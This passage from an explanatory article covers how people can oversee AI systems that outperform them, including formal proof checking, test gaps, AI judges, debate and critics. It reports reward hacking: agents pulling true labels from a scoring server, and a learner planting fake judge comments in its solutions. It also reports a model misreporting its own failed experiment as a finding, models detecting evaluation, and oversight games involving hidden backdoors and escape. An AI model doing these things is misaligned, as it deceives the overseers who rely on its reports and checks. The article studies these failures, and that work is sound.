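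If the training mostly improves reliability, what a learner can reach depends on its pretraining, and so largely on what people have written. It could still outperform all of those people by making fewer mistakes. For example, a proof may need 50 familiar steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete the whole proof in about 0.5 per cent of tries. At 99 per cent per step, it would succeed in 61 per cent. If the training can also create new abilities, human writing does not permanently limit the learner, much as human games did not limit AlphaZero.

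### Problems that no teacher had solved

Mathematics in 2026 has the clearest cases of learners surpassing every available teacher, because nobody could have demonstrated the solutions or labelled them correct in advance.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system had solved a problem about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that the equations for a fluid pushed by an outside force can develop a singularity, at which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents needed about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to put the proof into Lean,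 a language in which a computer can check proofs. Credit is in dispute because two mathematicians had made a breakthrough in August using a similar approach, after working on related problems for almost a year with much help from AI.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. OpenAI says it completely solved 63 per cent of the 372. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

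Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. In the same announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI reported that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Under this hypothesis, certain logic puzzles must take exponentially longer to solve as they grow, and computer scientists had based many other results on it. The mathematics and computer science results both passed Lean's check, according to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026). Whether a proof passes that check doesn't depend on what experts believe. A learner that imitated experts, or was rewarded for winning their approval, would have had good reason to keep treating the hypothesis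 as true.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and Claude, an AI model, had worked on it together for months. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

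None of these projects compared a model before and after training against tests, so they don't settle the dispute over new ability, but they do show why the dispute can matter less in practice. If a test reliably identifies a correct proof, a system can make a million attempts and keep the only one that succeeds. Without such a test, that proof would be lost among 999,999 wrong ones, many of them plausible.

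### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a precise statement and then a proof of it. The software breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved.

The kernel treats each statement as a type of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A, then C", one can run this procedure and feed its output to a second procedure that proves "if B, then C". The kernel accepts this because the first procedure's output has the type that the second takes as input. If somebody feeds the proof of A straight into the second procedure, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. Checking 17 million lines requires a great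 many such comparisons, but no mathematical insight.

Until recently, people wrote such proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors.

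The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean had a bug that could have let a false proof through. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof therefore used several checkers, written in different programming languages. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers certified the result within about a day of its release.

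### Is it the right statement?

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check whether that statement says what they meant. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which one might write like this:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It should have required a, b and c to be greater than zero.

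Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Lean's website includes a proof that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor, and defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides. If someone leaves out the requirement that a prime be greater than 1, then 1 also counts as prime. Since 1 divides every number, the theorem becomes trivial, and Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of it. A learner rewarded for any accepted proof has a strong incentive to find mistakes like this.

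Some theorems' formal statements are harder to check than others. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, where experts had examined its wording, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to state. The company Axiom has a formal proof, but the meaning of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since random mistakes would probably have made the theorem false.

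Formal statements can also fall short of what a paper claims. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not said that it did. One of the papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

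The papers without formal proofs carry more risk. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of these results could have problems. Within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues call repairs normal in research mathematics. The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error, and none had been checked in Lean.

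A correct statement and an accepted proof establish that the theorem is true. They don't explain why it is true, which troubles many mathematicians, but an overseer who only needs to know whether it is true can rely on them.

### Programs that pass every test

Software usually has a weaker kind of test. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing shows only that the program is right on that input.

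For example, suppose a program has to say whether a given year is a leap year, and it is tested on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Three wrong programs also pass all four tests.

| The program's rule for a leap year | Tests passed | Wrong answers for 2001–2400 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
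| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| The year is 2020 or 2024 | 4 of 4 | 95 |
| The correct rule | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Suppose a learner now makes 20 attempts. Three use the first rule, each of the other three rules appears once, and the remaining 14 attempts fail. All six passing programs get the same reward, so training does not favour the correct one. If training continues until every attempt passes, and the six programs stay in their original proportions, the pass rate rises from 30 to 100 per cent, but the share of correct programs rises only from 5 to 17 per cent.

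Adding the years 2000 and 2100 to the tests would reject all three wrong programs. But choosing those two years requires knowing where such programs go wrong. Testing 34 years picked at random from the 400 would miss all three of the first rule's errors about 76 per cent of the time, though it would almost certainly expose the program that lists only 2020 and 2024. A learner can also pass any fixed set of tests by memorising the expected outputs, if it can find them out. The Claude agents that extracted true labels from a scoring server did much the same thing.

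The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, may also reject a correct program for faults that unit tests seldom measure, such as duplicating existing code, running too slowly or being hard to change. Training does not penalize the learner for these faults, just as it did not penalize DeepSeek-R1-Zero for unreadable reasoning.

An overseer can sometimes test a program on every possible input. The leap-year program could run on all 400 years, if somebody has a reliable list of the answers. Most programs accept far too many inputs for that. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. A programmer can instead specify what the program must do for every input and have Lean check a proof that it does so. The programmer still has to specify the right behavior. If the specification omits the rule about centuries, Lean would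 certify a program that gets 2100 wrong.

When the test is complete and the statement is right, an overseer can check whether a result is correct no matter how much more skilled the learner is. A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to a student's exercise as it would to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When the test is incomplete, the overseer has to examine the test itself, looking for wrong answers that would pass and adding cases the learner has not seen. This gets harder as the learner improves, because it can find gaps that the test's designers never thought of.

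## Is checking easier than doing?

Most work has no complete automatic test, so an overseer has to judge it. How well that works depends on the generation–verification gap, which is the difference between how well someone can produce a correct answer and how well they can recognise one.

A completed Sudoku is easy to check. Someone who couldn't solve the puzzle can still confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. A long program is harder to check, because one overlooked case in thousands of lines can make it wrong. A doctor who reads a treatment plan can check the doses and the drug interactions, but can't see how the same patient would have done on a different plan. A company's ten-year strategy gets a single trial, and luck affects the result. Until the ten years are up, the board can only judge the reasoning, which takes much the same skill as devising a strategy.

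### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists have a precise version of the Sudoku case. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Finding a solution may take far longer, because the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem that is easy to check in this sense is also easy to solve.

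The idea that checking is easier than doing applies to fewer tasks than it seems to. Adding up the 21 distances in a van's route shows whether the route is under 45 kilometres, but not whether it is the shortest, because that also depends on every other possible order. Similarly, whether a program is correct depends on what it does with every possible input. The theory does not apply to treatment plans or strategies at all, because nobody has an exact rule for what counts as a right answer.

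*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual gap and an aesthetic one. People often recognise a name they could not recall, and they can admire Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. Complexity theory doesn't explain these last two gaps, so researchers have to measure them.

### How large is the gap in language models?

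Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's answers improve when it discards the ones it judges wrong. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it kept minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 90 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 60 per cent of the answers it keeps are right, and the gap is 20 percentage points.

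On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while larger models usually gained something. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one point for every model, including one that answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact apparently has little basis for rejecting its own wrong guess.

The team also used 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, in which a full check covers only 12 groups of four digits. A 72-billion-parameter model got 9 per cent of its answers right, and 26 per cent of the answers it kept after checking were right. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family got 2 per cent right and gained nothing by checking. So a particular model may be unable to check answers to a task even when checking is easy in principle. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of mathematics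 being checked during pretraining, but very little Sudoku.

Different ways of checking caught different errors. One small model gained 5.3 points by labelling answers correct or incorrect, 2.8 by reasoning first and then giving a score, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both checks. When models trained on the answers they had accepted, further checking added almost nothing after two or three rounds.

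Davidson and colleagues got a more favourable result for facts. They taught open models from four families 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could recall it, and later training on unrelated material damaged their recall more than their recognition. When the team replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

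OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It recalled the scores of basketball games from around 2013 about half the time. When the team proposed a score, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and 12 per cent of the wrong ones, so its acceptance raised the odds that a score was right almost sevenfold.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues' models had to reject wrong answers they had just produced. Plausible errors are harder to reject. On weekly pop charts, for example, frontier models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later.

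### Does learning to solve teach a model to check?

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. They then tested both versions on six mathematics benchmarks and had them judge solutions written by another model.

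| Accuracy, per cent | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, after training to solve | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Solving, after training to check | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Checking, before either training | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Checking, after training to solve | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Checking, after training to check | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |

Training models to check answers improved their solving about as much as training them to solve did. The largest model also reached its answers with about a quarter as much text. But training to solve barely changed the smallest model's checking and made the middle-sized model's checking worse.

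The largest model is an exception, because training it to solve problems improved its checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to check. The asymmetry may therefore fade in models bigger than those Chen and colleagues tested. Their method also needs an answer key to reward correct judgments, so it cannot directly train a checker for treatment plans or strategies. Still, engineers who train a model to solve harder problems cannot assume that it will also get better at checking.

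### When the learner pulls ahead

Song and colleagues also had models check each other's answers. With the same checker, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers became stronger. They attribute this to errors that are harder to detect, but part of the reason is that stronger models make fewer errors for the checker to remove. If a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 20 points for a model that is right 40 per cent of the time, but by only about 5 points for one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

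Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of a difference in skill more directly. They modelled oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles and received a separate rating for each. The Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

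where G and H are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings in that game. Equal ratings give each side a 50 per cent chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins 9 per cent of the time.

The team then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies. They expected ratings to stay flat while models were too weak to play the game, then rise with ability, then level off once more ability no longer helped. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. In the four oversight games, the important question was which role gained more from extra ability.

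Suppose a Guard leads an equally capable Houdini by 400 points in some game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. Against a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability, the Guard loses its lead and wins half the time. If extra ability did not help Houdinis in this game, the Guard would still win 91 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues also analysed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In the same example, a 200-point step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so two in a row succeed 58 per cent of the time, which is better than a single 400-point step. Four 100-point steps succeed only 52 per cent of the time, because there are more chances to fail.

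The last column below gives their estimates of the best number of steps when the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Who gains from extra ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among villagers who vote to expel it | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a program | Both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
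| Wargames | Escape from a simulated AI company | The Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates fall further as the difference in ability grows.

These percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. The models were prompted to play a villain, and in Wargames another model decided whether the escape had worked. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Stronger Houdinis did better in the backdoor game because more of their backdoors worked, and the Guards had no more trouble spotting the working ones. Chatbot Arena scores partly measure what people like. The chain estimates extend straight lines fitted to single games and treat each step's failures as independent. The comparison between games is more useful because it shows that a stronger learner does not gain the same advantage in every game.

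### Judges that make the same mistakes

When human experts are scarce, engineers often have one AI model judge another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether such judges share the errors of the models they assess. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that each get 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1 per cent, so they would agree on 65 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, their similarity is about 0.4. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

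Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51, so the judge had overrated both and ranked them in the wrong order.

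Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a panel of the best models will provide fewer independent judgments than it has members. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, and the correlation between similarity and generous marks does not prove that similarity causes them.

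Differences between models also help in training. In 12 pairings of a weak teacher with a strong student, the student improved most on the tasks where its errors differed most from the teacher's.

### Work without clear criteria

Shared errors are especially hard to find when nobody can settle the answer with a test. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which people do reliably even if they cannot define a bus exactly. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether, and a panel of them would have approved a paper that assumed the aether existed.

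Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, discuss plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The agents would eventually help assess whether the next generation of agents is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers have to judge how much each indirect test proves and how the results fit together.

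They argue that such an assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

A reviewer can be misled even if every study is sound within its limits. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but share an unnoticed assumption. Suppose each paper has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5 per cent.

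This is an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't estimate how often such errors would occur. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that science usually corrects its mistakes through later evidence, whereas here the evidence might arrive only after someone has released a dangerous system. The people who supervised nine Claude agents found it much quicker to verify the agents' ideas than it would have been to come up with them, although they had true labels to check the results against.

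### Experts who can still check

Human judgment works better when the checkers know the job well. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria it applies to human work. In the round that Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected each of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

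Some of the faults took expertise to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could have counted the missing answers, but a grader had to understand the experiment to see that the conclusion was wrong.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade, so a high score does not show that a model can do the whole job. Replacing the human graders with models could introduce the bias that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges, which favour models similar to themselves.

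The graders in these tests were still better at the work than the learners, so the results support expert checking while graders keep that advantage. They don't show how well it would work with a learner that had surpassed Epoch's staff.

### What a clean sample proves

Grading by hand is slow, so an overseer will usually check a sample. Suppose the overseer picks 300 outputs at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)^300. For an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.049. The overseer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. For n clean outputs, the limit is roughly 3/n. Finding one error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

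The calculation assumes that the overseer catches every error in the sample. If they miss 70 per cent of errors, as evaluators did in one of the tests of preference-trained models, the limit rises to 3.3 per cent. The sample sets no limit on the rate of errors that the overseer cannot recognise.

A limit of 1 per cent is also too loose to rule out rare disasters. Imagine a learner that answers 10 million medical questions a month and gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers, or about 100 times a month. A sample of 300 answers would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including a case. The overseer would need about 300,000 clean answers to establish, with the same confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US safety standard for nuclear reactors that limits core damage to less than one case per 10,000 years of operation.

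The result applies only to the conditions under which the overseer drew the sample. If a new drug comes onto the market, or engineers update the model, the old sample no longer describes the answers patients are getting. Testing can also change the conditions. Davidson and colleagues saw signs that recent frontier models detected when they were being evaluated. An overseer can reduce that problem by sampling from ordinary use, but still has to draw a new sample whenever the model or its work changes.

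## Do critics and debates help a weaker judge?

People can often confirm an error once someone points it out, even if they could not find it themselves. Researchers have therefore tried helping a weaker judge with a second AI model that looks for faults in the first model's work.

### One question and three kinds of help

Suppose a model produces a timetable for a conference with 200 talks in eight rooms, along with a claim that nobody has to be in two places at once. The organiser has an hour to decide whether to publish it.

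In consultancy, the model argues for its answer without an opponent, and the organiser can ask it questions. It might truthfully explain that it placed the busiest speakers first and then filled the gaps, even if the timetable contains a clash. Researchers use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human approval, in which nobody argues the other side.

A critic is a model that points out faults. When checking a conference schedule, it might write that Dr Osei speaks in Room 3 until 10.45 but chairs a panel in Room 7 from 10.30. The organiser can confirm this by looking up two entries. If the critic reports no clash, the organiser has no particular entries to check and must decide how much to trust the critic.

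In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Each is rewarded if the organiser sides with it, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The first model might reply that Dr Osei chairs only the second half of the panel. The other could then quote the panel's entry, which lists one chair for the whole session.

### The theory and its weak point

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to help a weaker judge in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

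They also gave a mathematical argument, which a board game can illustrate. Suppose a model claims that White can force a win within 80 moves, and that there are ten legal moves at each turn. Checking the claim directly would mean examining 10^80 lines of play. In a debate, one model plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge checks only that the moves are legal and who won. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true, so the judge needs to read just one game.

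*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises the general result that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to a polynomial number of steps can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably much larger.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose it defends a false claim with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. If it attacks a step at random, it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the bad one. The judge can't treat the honest debater's failure to find the error as proof that the argument is sound, but can't dismiss every long argument either, because some are correct.

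In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different game called prover–estimator debate. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the smaller claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check. If one of 100 steps is false, the estimator doesn't have to find it. It can give every step a probability of 0.99, and if the prover picks a true one, the estimate is off by only 0.01.

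However, an estimator that is slightly unsure might also give 0.99 to every step of a sound argument, and whether the conclusion holds then depends on the difference between 0.99 and 1. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. An honest prover has to find such an argument, and some true claims may not have one.

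Guan and Hou trained language models to play both roles on reading questions. The models did not become more truthful. They learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. With only one billion parameters, they may have been too weak to break up a claim sensibly. Even so, a game that rewards honesty in theory does not guarantee that training will produce an honest strategy.

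### Early experiments

The first tests had mixed results. In 2022 William Saunders and others found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise.

In many debate experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the usual set-up, which Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the text is a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the debaters can show the judge verified quotations from it. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others found that debate helped both human and AI judges under these conditions. The debaters helped partly by retrieving evidence, though, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when judges could see the text.

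In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and others tested judges who could see the whole problem, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. They noted that the theory covers only debaters fully trained on the judge's verdicts, while theirs had just been told to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training the debaters.

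### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate works. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One model wrote a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Both models then presented arguments, and the judge, which could see the whole problem, ruled on whether the solution was right.

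Their score is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. For right answers,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. If 74 per cent of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 74 per cent accurate. But its F1 is 0.85 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, for an average of only 0.43.

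The table gives these averages multiplied by 100, from the team's later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
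| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. A single critique did as well as a full debate, so the rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three pairs where debate helped, it lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points, because the judge did better after consultancy.

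Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage. They also reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judges that debate helped had worked through the problem themselves in 91 to 100 per cent of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, and otherwise just summarised what the critic had said.

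The experiment cannot show whether both conditions are necessary, because it had only five pairs and the conditions held or failed together in every one. The later post also casts doubt on how much checking the judges did. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of the critic's mistakes will have been on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping".

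Whether debate appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. When the team added mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy. But it scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, so debate looked helpful only because consultancy had lowered the judge's score.

A commenter on the post objected that letting the critic agree makes this a more elaborate grading system, not an adversarial debate. The experiment does not show what happens when the critic is trying to mislead. But it suggests that an overseer with an honest critic could, before relying on the critic, test whether it classifies questions with known answers better than the judge does alone.

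### People who read debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five versions of an experiment. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them before giving up. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

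After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but accuracy in that group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final accuracy could also be due to chance.

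Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helped people answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it, but the later figure was not significantly better than guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing. Confidence also helped show which individual verdicts were more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate on the question, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though here that would have meant checking 72 per cent of all verdicts.

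The results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 (a drop that could be due to chance) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. In other runs, the researchers told models to hold a false belief but to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

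Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably more accurate. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, whether or not they were right. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas.

The human study and Elasky and colleagues' study used very different tasks. A judge can test a critic's claim about a program by working through an input, but the people in the human study had no sources to consult and could only weigh one short argument against another. One debater in that study always had to defend a falsehood, while Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct answer. Because of these differences, and because none of Elasky and colleagues' judges was human, the two studies don't show that people are better judges of debates than AI models are. In both studies, hearing from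 an advocate alone was little or no help.

### Training against a judge and a critic

A judge that works well today may fail once a learner has trained on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

The learner, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training, judged each solution eight times without knowing the answer. If six of the eight verdicts accepted a solution, the learner received a reward of 0.75. In debate training, the same learner also played the critic and received the remaining 0.25 in that role.

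| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The judge itself solved only about 67 per cent of such problems, so the learner outperformed it even without a critic. Adding the critic closed 45 per cent of the remaining gap between the learner and the model trained on known answers.

The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The learner began to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Training with a critic is therefore much safer when the overseer has no known answers for locating the peak.

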